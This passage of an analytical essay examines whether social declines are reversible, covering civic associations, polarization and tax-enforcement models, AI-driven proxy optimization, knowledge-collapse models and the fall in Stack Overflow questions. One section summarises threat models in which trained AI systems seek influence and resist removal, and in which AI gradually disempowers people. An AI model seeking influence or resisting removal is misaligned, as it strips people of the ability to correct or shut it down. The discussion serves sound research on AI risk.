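Critics have long argued that membership series exaggerate the decline. A series built from associations that were large in the middle of the century will tend to peak then, and will miss newer and informal groups. Everett Carll Ladd, a political scientist, pointed out in the 1990s that many local parents' groups had left the national Parent-Teacher Association but continued to meet. Pamela Paxton, a sociologist, analysed two decades of survey answers in *Is Social Capital Declining in the United States?* (1999) and found that trust in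 other people had fallen but overall membership in associations had not.

Official figures on volunteering support the critics to some extent. The New York Sun's *Study* describes a federal report that followed volunteering from 1974. The rate reached a low of 20.4 per cent in 1989 and later rose to 27, partly because many more teenagers volunteered, while membership in the old associations was falling. This pattern is compatible with Skocpol's argument, since a teenager who spends a Saturday cleaning a park does not learn to run a federation, but it is harder to reconcile with a general retreat from civic life.

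Another objection is that many of the federations counted in the peak excluded black Americans, and many admitted only men or gave women a separate, lesser body. Putnam and Garrett acknowledge this at length, and Skocpol thinks that changing views about race and sex were one reason people abandoned the old orders. Part of the decline was therefore a loss that few people would want to reverse. The objection affects how one values the decline more than whether it happened, but it makes a return to 1960 membership figures a poor definition of recovery.

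### How much of the decline proxies explain

Very little of this decline can be traced to proxy optimization with any confidence. In his earlier book *Bowling Alone* (2000), Putnam attributed perhaps half of the decline in civic engagement to less active generations replacing an unusually active one, up to a quarter to television and other electronic entertainment, and about a tenth each to suburban sprawl and to pressures of time and money.

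Television is the cause in that list most likely to involve a proxy. Commercial broadcasters sold audiences to advertisers, so they chose programmes by ratings, which measure how many people watch and not how much they valued the evening. Proxy optimization directly accounts for less than television's full share of the decline, which is about a quarter, because people would have stayed at home to watch even if nobody had measured the audience. Putnam also thought television had helped make later generations less active, so its effects overlap with those of generational change.

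Skocpol's account also suggests that an advocacy group that judges its strength by the size of its mailing list and the donations it brings in will invest in better letters rather than local meetings. The list then grows, but the members become less able to act together. This is an interpretation of her history, not something she measured. The groups also had other good reasons to work in Washington, where Congress and the courts were making decisions that mattered to them.

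Volunteering now has numerical targets. Points of Light wants to double the number of American volunteers to 150 million by 2035. UPS employees reached a target of 30 million volunteer hours in April 2026, four years early, WTOP News reports. A target for the number of volunteers is easiest to meet with short, one-off events, which would raise the count without training anyone to organise. But hours per volunteer were falling before Points of Light announced its target, and there is no evidence that such targets caused the fall.

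### Simulated legislators and a common threat

People who join groups and volunteer may still be unable to act together if their representatives refuse to cooperate. In *Polarization and tipping points*, Macy, Ma and colleagues (2021) built a simulated legislature to find out why the pandemic had failed to unite American politicians, and whether polarization can pass a point after which even a shared danger does not reverse it.

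It has 100 members, 50 in each of two parties. Each member holds a position between −1 and +1 on ten issues. The positions start at random near the middle, so the parties do not differ at first. At each step the program picks one member and one colleague, and calculates the distance between them:

D = β × (party difference) + (1 − β) × (issue difference)

The party difference is 0 if two members belong to the same party and 1 if they don't. The issue difference runs from 0 for complete agreement to 1 for complete disagreement. The weight β is the strength of party identity. The member will probably move towards the colleague on the issues if D is small and away if D is large. A second setting, intolerance (α), determines how much difference members tolerate. The chances of moving closer and moving away are equal when D is 1 − α.

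Macy and colleagues raised party identity until the parties split, then started again from a fully polarized legislature and lowered it. With intolerance at 0.1, the parties came back together only when party identity was far below the level at which they had split. At 0.3, a much weaker party identity split them, and they stayed apart even when party identity fell to zero. Raising and lowering intolerance produced a similar gap between the thresholds for splitting and coming back together.

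The equation shows why weakening partisanship fails. The table gives the chance that a member moves towards a colleague from the other party under the model's rule, with intolerance at 0.3. The first results column uses an issue difference of 0.18, which is typical of the random start.

| Party identity (β) | Chance of moving closer, at the start | Chance of moving closer, fully polarized |
|---|---|---|
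| 0.8 | 20% | 5% |
| 0.6 | 57% | 5% |
| 0.2 | 97% | 5% |
| 0 | 99% | 5% |

At the start the parties have no real disagreements, so party identity is the main thing that can drive members apart. Once the parties disagree about everything, the issues alone keep members at the maximum distance, so the division that party loyalty created can persist without it.

The common threat enters as an eleventh issue on which everyone strongly agrees. Macy and colleagues varied how much weight members gave it and how polarized they were when it arrived, with intolerance and party identity both at 0.5. A threat with enough weight nearly always reunited the parties, even from close to full polarization. One with too little weight almost never did, even if it arrived before the parties had divided, and disagreement spread from the old issues to the threat itself. At intermediate weights, the result depended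 on how polarized the legislature already was, and at one setting two runs with identical parameters had opposite outcomes.

Much of this depends on the assumption that people move away from those they dislike. In most earlier models, influence only drew people together, so nothing would push two opposed parties back towards the extremes. The simulated members also never retire or lose an election, whereas a real legislature can change because voters replace its members. The simulated legislature has no leaders, lobbyists or voters. Every member is equally likely to influence every other, and all have the same intolerance and attachment to party.

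Macy and colleagues do not claim that their model predicts real events, and they have not calibrated it. An earlier model by some of the same researchers did fit the voting records of 30 US Congresses, but it used different equations, so that fit does not validate this one. They see some support in how mask-wearing became a partisan badge during the pandemic, but this is a weak test because the pandemic was the puzzle that led them to build the model. They also caution against applying the result to polarization among voters or in the media. The model shows that a fold in partisan cooperation is possible under simple assumptions. One sign of such a fold would be a legislature in which party loyalty had weakened for years while votes remained just as divided.

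### Tax enforcement that depends on taxes

Collective action also needs money, which most governments raise from people who could try to avoid paying. In the preprint *Analytical modelling of compliance dynamics under fiscal feedback*, Meacci, Muñoz and Nuño (2026) ask when taxpayers can tip from mostly honest to mostly dishonest.

Suppose a government spends a fixed share of its revenue on catching tax evaders. If some people stop paying, revenue falls and the enforcement budget falls with it. Inspectors then catch a smaller share of evaders, so expected fines fall and evasion becomes more profitable. People who see others getting away with it begin to copy them, and revenue falls further. The loop also runs the other way, since each person who starts paying again helps fund the inspectors who deter everyone else.

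The table follows this loop using the model's standard rates, with a fine equal to 30 years' tax and an enforcement budget of about 3 per cent of revenue. The protected budget is a fixed sum that equals the tied budget when everyone pays. The last two columns show how fast the number of evaders grows or shrinks per year.

| Share of people who pay | Evaders caught each year, tied budget | Change in evaders, tied budget | Change in evaders, protected budget |
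|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly 100% | 3.0% | −3.0% | −3.0% |
| 80% | 2.4% | −1.2% | −3.2% |
| 50% | 1.5% | +0.3% | −3.5% |
| 30% | 0.9% | +0.3% | −3.7% |
| 10% | 0.3% | −0.4% | −3.9% |

With the tied budget, a society that starts honest stays honest and recovers from a shock that leaves 80 per cent of people paying. If a shock cuts the share who pay below about 59 per cent, evasion spreads until only 19 per cent pay. The spread stops there because few payers are left to recruit. With the protected budget, the number of evaders shrinks from every starting point, so there is only one stable state.

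Tying the inspection budget to tax revenue is not enough to create a tipping threshold. If inspectors catch evaders and make them resume paying, with no fine, the model has one stable state at any budget, because the fall in the number of payers available to copy evaders exactly offsets the fall in detection. A threshold appears only when falling revenue also weakens people's incentive to pay, through smaller expected fines or less education about why evasion is wrong. The fine must also be large. If one payer in a thousand starts evading spontaneously each year, the threshold appears only when the fine exceeds about 4.7 years' tax, more than many authorities charge for a single year's evasion.

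Larger fines make enforcement cheaper but make recovery harder relative to staying honest. With a fine of 10 years' tax, an honest society must spend 5.4 per cent of its revenue on enforcement to stay honest, and a collapsed one must spend 5.8 per cent to recover. With a fine of 100 years' tax, the figures are 1.0 and 1.8 per cent. A government that looks only for the cheapest way to keep people honest may therefore end up with a system that is hard to repair.

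Meacci and colleagues also ran the model through a full cycle, with a fine of 30 years' tax. They lowered the enforcement share from 6 per cent to 1 over 3,000 years, then raised it at the same rate. Compliance collapsed at about 2.3 per cent and returned at about 4.2. When the budget is held constant, the thresholds are closer together, at 2.7 and 3.7 per cent, so nearly half of the gap in the cycle comes from the system's slow response. Slow recovery matters at least as much as the fold here. Even with a budget 50 per cent above the return threshold, evaders take 87 years to fall below 5 per cent of the population.

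The rates come from an earlier theoretical model, not from tax records, so neither the collapse nor the 87 years is a forecast. Meacci and colleagues say the next step is to estimate the rates. They also assume that all taxpayers are alike and owe the same amount, and they warn that their conclusion about protected budgets is specific to this simple population. If rich and poor taxpayers contribute different amounts, for example, a fold could arise in other ways.

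The result for protected budgets also assumes that an office with a fixed budget catches the same share of evaders however many there are. That may hold for random audits, but each case takes staff time. An office that can process 300 cases a year could catch 30 per cent of 1,000 evaders but only 3 per cent of 10,000. The chance of being caught would then fall as evasion spread, and the loop could return even if the budget stayed the same. The government must also find the money when revenue is low. If only 19 per cent of people paid, the protected budget in the example would take about 16 per cent of revenue instead of 3 per cent.

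Civic associations may face a similar loop. When members leave an association that pays its organisers from dues, it can afford fewer organisers and then recruits fewer new members. Nobody has measured whether this effect is strong enough to create two stable states. AmeriCorps weakened the loop for many charities by supplying workers whose pay did not depend on how many local people joined or gave. But the cuts of 2025 showed that outside funding can be lost when the government changes.

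## The argument that drift driven by AI would be hard to undo

In most of the earlier cases, someone could reduce the pressure. Governments cut phosphorus and fishing, day-care managers cancelled a fine, and users of X could switch off its algorithm. The main worry about AI is that it might weaken people's ability to make such corrections, so that they can no longer reverse a change when they want to.

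### Getting what can be measured

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano points out that trial and error works best on goals that people can measure quickly. A campaigner can test many messages to see which ones persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but Bob can't use the same method to find out whether voting for Alice would help create the society he wants. Machine learning tries enormous numbers of strategies and keeps those that score well, so Christiano expects it to widen the gap between how well people can pursue goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. Police forces, for example, might get much better at lowering reported crime without preventing any more crime.

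In this account, the pressure is proxy optimization strengthened by AI, and it erodes people's ability to steer society by thinking and talking about the future they want. Christiano expects people to cope for a while by noticing failed proxies, improving them and banning abuses. But as the world grows more complex, this repair work becomes too hard for unaided people, and the systems that take it over also pursue measurable goals. Eventually, millions of systems pursuing simple goals work against any large reform.

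Christiano argues for this feedback but does not estimate its strength, so his argument does not establish whether there are two thresholds. He also describes an obstacle to reform that arises from competition. A country that restrains AI falls behind its rivals economically and militarily, so it has a strong reason to give up the restraint. This obstacle is not hysteresis, because the old state fails to return when countries are unwilling to keep the pressure off. An agreement among rivals could solve that problem, but would not by itself overcome hysteresis.

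In the second half of the essay, Christiano argues that a more abrupt change could take society past a point of no return. Some AI systems might learn to seek influence because it helps them score well in training. Once society depends on many such systems, a war or natural disaster could set off a chain of failures, leaving people with powerful systems that they could not remove. This argument depends on AI systems actively resisting removal, which lakes and fish stocks do not do, and Christiano says he does not know how often training would produce such systems.

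### An economy, a culture and a state that need people less

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well partly because they need people. Employers need workers, who then have money to spend. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and cultures need people to pass on ideas. If AI takes over these roles, the need disappears. The pressure is competition, since firms and states that keep people in charge may lose to those that do not. This pressure would erode human influence over all three systems.

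States funded by oil revenue are a partial precedent, because governments that do not depend on taxes from their citizens tend to be less responsive to those citizens. Several feedbacks could then make citizens' loss of influence hard to reverse. If people expect AI to take over a job, they stop training for it, which makes the AI harder to do without. Companies that profit from automation can spend those profits to influence laws and public opinion.

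Fixing one system can also weaken another. If a government taxes the profits of AI companies and pays every citizen an income, people can still buy what they need, but they depend for their living on a government that no longer needs their work for its revenue.

Kulveit and colleagues call the loss of influence "effectively irreversible", but they list the tipping points as a question for future research. They argue that the feedbacks exist but largely assume that they are strong enough to make the loss irreversible. Scheffer and Carpenter warned against drawing this kind of conclusion from verbal reasoning about feedback loops.

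Part of the argument holds even without a strong feedback. Even brutal governments have needed people to staff their armies and grow their food, and the ones that failed to meet basic needs eventually collapsed. If AI removed that dependence, it would remove a force that used to push societies back. In the ball-in-a-valley picture, the valley floor would become flat. The ball would not roll away by itself, but it would not roll back after a disturbance either.

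Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios contain only feedbacks that make matters worse. He expects people to organise against changes that harm them, and thinks this could make the path of AI branch or reverse. The criticism is fair if the scenarios are read as forecasts, since they describe a society heading for disaster with little serious opposition. It does less to undermine the claim that opposition would be weak. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons for that claim, such as that workers lose bargaining power when they can no longer usefully strike. Jedlička also lists lock-in among the social mechanisms the scenarios neglect, and lock-in would make reversal harder.

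### Correcting one proxy after another

The most natural reply is that people keep correcting proxies as failures appear. The NHS, for example, repeatedly dropped indicators from its bonus scheme. If people catch each failure within a few years, no single drift should go far enough to become permanent. Christiano accepts that this will work for a while.

However, replacing a bad proxy only ends the pressure. The good it damaged still has to recover, and the earlier evidence suggests this can be slow. Switching off X's algorithm did not move opinions back within seven weeks, and lost trust may take a decade or more to return. If the next drift begins before recovery is complete, the losses accumulate.

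Suppose a good stands at 60 points. A drift lowers it by 10 points over two years, people correct the cause, and the good then regains 2 points a year. If a new drift begins every five years, the good has three years to recover and regains only 6 of the 10 points. It stands at 56 after one cycle and at 40 after five cycles, or 25 years. If a new drift begins every seven years, the good has five years to recover and returns to 60 each time.

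This example has no tipping threshold. Every correction succeeds and recovery starts at once, but with drifts five years apart, the good still loses a third of its value in a generation. If it recovered at one point a year, roughly the rate at which trust rose in Denmark, the drifts would have to be 12 years apart for it to recover fully.

A steady 2 points a year is a simplification. A slow-recovering stock recovers faster the further it is below normal, so repeated drifts push it down to a level where it regains as much between drifts as it loses in each one. The table shows how far below normal the stock would be at the end of each cycle once it had settled into this pattern. It assumes that every drift lowers the stock by 10 points, however low it already is.

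| Recovery time | Remaining gap, drift every five years | Remaining gap, drift every seven years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 12 points | 6 points |
| 10 years | 29 points | 15 points |
| 20 years | 62 points | 35 points |

With a recovery time of 20 years and a drift every five, the gap would exceed the 60 points the good started with, so the good would run out before the gap reached its full size. With a recovery time of five years, the loss is modest and stable.

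Catching the problem earlier helps a great deal. In the simple version with a drift every five years, a correction after one year instead of two would limit the loss to 5 points and leave more than enough time, four years, to regain them. Repairing at least 3.4 points a year would also work. Rapid progress in AI would make recovery harder if each new generation of systems brought new proxies before people had repaired the damage from the last.

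All of these numbers are invented, and nobody has measured how often AI causes such drifts or how much harm each one does. The calculation still shows a weakness in the reply, because a record of successful corrections is little evidence about the good itself. If officials track only the proxies, they will see one failure after another corrected while the unmeasured good declines. Christiano raises the related concern that people who deal well with small sudden failures may never get a medium-sized warning that would persuade them to prepare for a large one.

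### A model in which shared knowledge collapses

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which AI can create a fold. The working paper has not been peer reviewed, and its authors describe the analysis as purely theoretical.

In the model, a good decision needs two kinds of knowledge. A doctor, for example, needs general knowledge of how a disease works and specific knowledge of the patient's symptoms. Learning usually produces both. A programmer who tracks down a rare bug to fix her own system also helps strangers with the same problem if she writes up the solution. If an AI system can give her accurate advice on her particular case, she has less reason to learn, and everyone else loses what she would have contributed.

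The model has five main quantities:

- X, the community's stock of general knowledge
- e, the effort each person puts into learning
- τ, the accuracy of the AI's advice on individual cases
- I, the size of the community that pools its knowledge
- Σ², the speed at which the world changes and makes old knowledge obsolete

From one period to the next, the stock follows

1/X<sub>t+1</sub> = 1/(X<sub>t</sub> + λIe<sub>t</sub>) + Σ²

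where λ is the amount that a unit of effort adds to general knowledge. People add to the stock by learning, and change in the world wears it away. Effort falls when the AI's advice is more accurate. It also falls when the stock is low, because knowing the details of a case is of little use to someone who does not understand the subject. Less knowledge therefore leads to less learning, which leads to less knowledge.

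Whether this feedback creates a collapse depends on the elasticity of effort, the percentage change in effort when its reward changes by 1 per cent. The critical value is 4. When the stock is small, the amount that becomes obsolete is roughly proportional to the square of the stock, so half the stock needs a quarter of the upkeep. The reward for learning is roughly proportional to the stock's square root, so halving the stock multiplies the reward by about 0.71. With an elasticity of 2, effort falls to a half, which more than covers the upkeep, and the stock grows back. With an elasticity of 6, effort falls to an eighth, which is too little to cover the upkeep, and the stock keeps shrinking.

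When the elasticity is below 4, more accurate AI lowers the stock of knowledge, possibly by a lot, but less accurate AI would let it return because the model has no fold. Above 4, a community can settle at either a high level of knowledge or none, as long as the AI's accuracy stays below a critical value. Past that value, knowledge collapses from any starting point.

The next table shows results from the model's equations for an elasticity of 6, a large community and otherwise arbitrary values. An accuracy of 1 would mean that the AI gives people as much information about their own case as they had before they began to learn. Stocks are percentages of the level the community would maintain without AI.

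| Accuracy of AI advice | Stock the community can maintain | Stock below which knowledge collapses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 2% |
| 0.10 | 83% | 5% |
| 0.20 | 60% | 10% |
| 0.25 | 44% | 16% |
| 0.30 | none | collapses from any level |

### Reversing the collapse

In this example, the community tips at an AI accuracy of about 0.27. The accuracy at which it can return depends on how far the stock of knowledge has fallen. Suppose accuracy rises to 0.30 and the stock begins to shrink. If a regulator reduces accuracy to 0.20 while the stock is still at 30 per cent, the stock recovers to 60 per cent. If the regulator waits until the stock is at 8 per cent, the same reduction fails, although a cut to 0.10 would still work. At 1 per cent, even banning the AI would not bring the knowledge back, as with a lake whose return threshold is below zero.

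Acemoglu and colleagues propose a two-stage policy. The regulator first suppresses the AI's personalised advice entirely, so that people learn for themselves, until the stock is safely above the collapse level. The regulator then allows the advice again but permanently caps its accuracy by adding random error. The plan works only if it begins while the stock is still high enough to recover without AI.

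The best cap on accuracy is also close to the tipping point. Moderately accurate advice makes people better off, and only highly accurate advice does more harm than good. For a very large community, the most beneficial accuracy approaches a fixed fraction of the critical accuracy, and this fraction is more than 80 per cent when the elasticity is above 4. A regulator who aimed for the best outcome but slightly misjudged the model's values could therefore cause a collapse.

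*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026), a critique of the model, points out that nobody has measured the elasticity on which all this depends. At an elasticity of 4, a 10 per cent cut in the reward for learning would reduce effort by about a third, which is a strong response. Training requirements can make effort less responsive. The Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary from the MIT research centre that published the model, acknowledges that in professions with mandatory training AI would erode shared knowledge without eliminating it.

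The critical elasticity is also higher if contributions to general knowledge fall more slowly than effort. If a 10 per cent cut in effort reduces those contributions by only about 5 per cent, the critical elasticity doubles to 8.

*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* also objects that the model assumes AI cannot produce general knowledge, that similar alarms about earlier technologies have a long history, and that the proposed policy is politically infeasible. The last objection seems right, at least for a complete suspension of useful advice. The history of similar alarms is weaker evidence, since earlier technologies rarely gave people advice tailored to their own cases.

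Acemoglu and colleagues partly answer the objection about AI-made knowledge by extending the model so that AI adds a fixed amount to the stock of knowledge each period. Complete collapse is then impossible, but the stock can still settle at a low level. They think AI is most likely to add real knowledge where a computer can check the answer, as in formal mathematical proofs. Where checking is slow or costly, AI systems may largely recycle what they already contain.

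In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins criticises the model for treating everyone as an identical learner who makes a single decision and then leaves. Real communities include older experts who spend much of their time preserving knowledge and passing it on, no matter how much an AI can tell them about their own problems. Robbins argues that even a few such people would change the result, because they would keep contributing when everyone else's effort fell.

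The example above supports this up to a point. At an accuracy of 0.20, a steady contribution equal to 0.1 per cent of what the community added before AI would remove the low state, so knowledge would eventually recover from any level. But at 0.30, the same contribution would only hold the stock at about 9 per cent. The experts would also need an income that did not depend on how many people wanted to learn, like the protected budget in the model of tax enforcement.

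### The fall in questions on Stack Overflow

The case that people cite most often as early evidence of such a decline is Stack Overflow, a website where programmers post questions and other programmers answer them in public. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) gives these counts from the site's public database:

| Period | New questions |
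|---|---|
| 2016 (peak year) | 2,183,926 |
| 2020 | 1,855,259 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |
| January to July 2026 | 12,322 |

The 1,442 questions in July 2026 were about 1.3 per cent of the monthly average for 2022. They were 34 per cent more than in June, but one month's rise from such a low level is not a recovery. The database leaves out deleted questions, so the early figures are probably too low and the true decline slightly steeper than it appears.

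The decline began years before ChatGPT. In *Questions Humans Still Ask*, Poleg warns against attributing everything after 2022 to AI, because a 2023 strike by the site's volunteer moderators and changes to its rules on AI content also affected the figures. Many users had long complained of hostile moderation. In one sample of 968 posts by newcomers, 49 per cent met obstacles such as closure, silence or unexplained negative votes. *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026) concludes that AI accelerated the decline but was not its only cause. It cites the company's layoffs of 28 per cent of its staff in October 2023, but these came almost a year after ChatGPT's launch, so they are poor evidence of an earlier problem.

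The older causes cannot easily explain the size of the fall. The number of questions fell by about 15 per cent a year between 2020 and 2022. Had it kept falling at that rate, it would have been roughly 817,000 in 2025, more than seven times the actual number.

The kinds of question that disappeared also suggest that AI was a cause. According to *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026), basic questions averaged 33 per cent of the total before generative AI arrived and made up less than 7 per cent three years later. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* describes research which found that, in the months after ChatGPT's launch, posts on existing topics fell by 13.4 per cent while questions that combined topics in new ways rose by 3.9 per cent. This is what one would expect if people took familiar problems to a chatbot. But by the end of 2025 the total had fallen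 so far that the number of intermediate and advanced questions must also have dropped by more than 90 per cent.

*Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) rules out a drop of more than 3.4 per cent in requests for information on the discussion site Reddit, though its main estimate covers only the period before mid-2023. By contrast, *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) reports that activity on Stack Overflow fell by 25 per cent over a similar period, mostly among newer users. Programming may be unusually easy for AI to take over because programmers can run the suggested code and see at once whether it works.

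The number of questions is only a proxy for shared knowledge. The roughly 24 million questions already on the site remain available, and many of the missing ones would have repeated them. The figures show that people contribute far less in public, an early step in the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, but not that programmers collectively know less or that their effort is elastic enough for shared knowledge to collapse.

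A feedback loop is plausible because people stop asking when answers are slow, and experts leave when there are few questions to answer. *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026) reports that on a smaller sister site for developers who work with the Ethereum blockchain, yearly questions fell from 8,316 in 2022 to 873 in 2025, while the median wait for a first answer rose from 3.35 hours to 12.83. But the most experienced members' share of accepted answers had already fallen from 53.5 per cent in 2020 to 10.9 per cent in 2022, so AI did not start the loss of experts.

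Nobody knows whether the questions would return, because the pressure remains and has probably grown. PPC Land cites surveys showing that the share of developers using AI tools rose from 76 to 84 per cent in a year. A test would require the tools to become unavailable or much less useful for some group of programmers. If those programmers soon went back to asking and answering in public, the decline would be reversible. If they tried to and found that the experts had gone, recovery would also depend on rebuilding the community.

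### How AI could speed up repair

AI might also shorten the time between a failure and its correction, or help a damaged good recover faster. AI systems could search complaints and records for signs that a proxy had stopped working, which might shorten the drift in the earlier calculation from two years to one. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest better forecasting tools, faster democratic procedures and AI delegates that argue for people's interests.

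AI could also make it easier to pool knowledge. In the model of knowledge collapse, better pooling always makes people better off and lets a community tolerate more accurate AI advice. But the benefit depends on how the system is designed. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) find that AI systems trained on local or specialised information reliably improve learning in their model, while replacing them with a single global system makes people worse informed about at least one subject. They also find that if a system updates too quickly, no choice of training data reliably improves learning.

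Other models allow more recovery than the one that ends in complete collapse. *Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web* (2026) models human skill, AI skill, and the size and quality of their shared archive, and finds conditions that lead to growth, rebound or repeated swings as well as collapse. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) simulates people who copy answers from an AI system but learn for themselves when a copied answer fails. This is enough to avoid the collective loss, as long as people can recognise a failure and still know how to learn. It also models how reliance on AI can erode the ability to learn.

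The optimistic case is weakest where people cannot check the repair. An AI system that looks for failing proxies needs its own measure of success, and Christiano's objection applies to that measure too. Kulveit and colleagues add that limits on AI usually sacrifice some profit or power, so the larger the sacrifice, the more reason companies and states have to evade the limits.

Hysteresis can also develop within groups of AI agents. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports simulations in which agents adopted one another's opinions and kept them after the original influence had gone. They switched only when an opposing influence passed a threshold, and then abruptly, as in Bouchaud's model. The agents had no individual memory and their underlying models did not change, so an operator could perhaps clear the shared opinion by restarting the whole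 group. Someone outside the group would first have to notice that the opinion was wrong.
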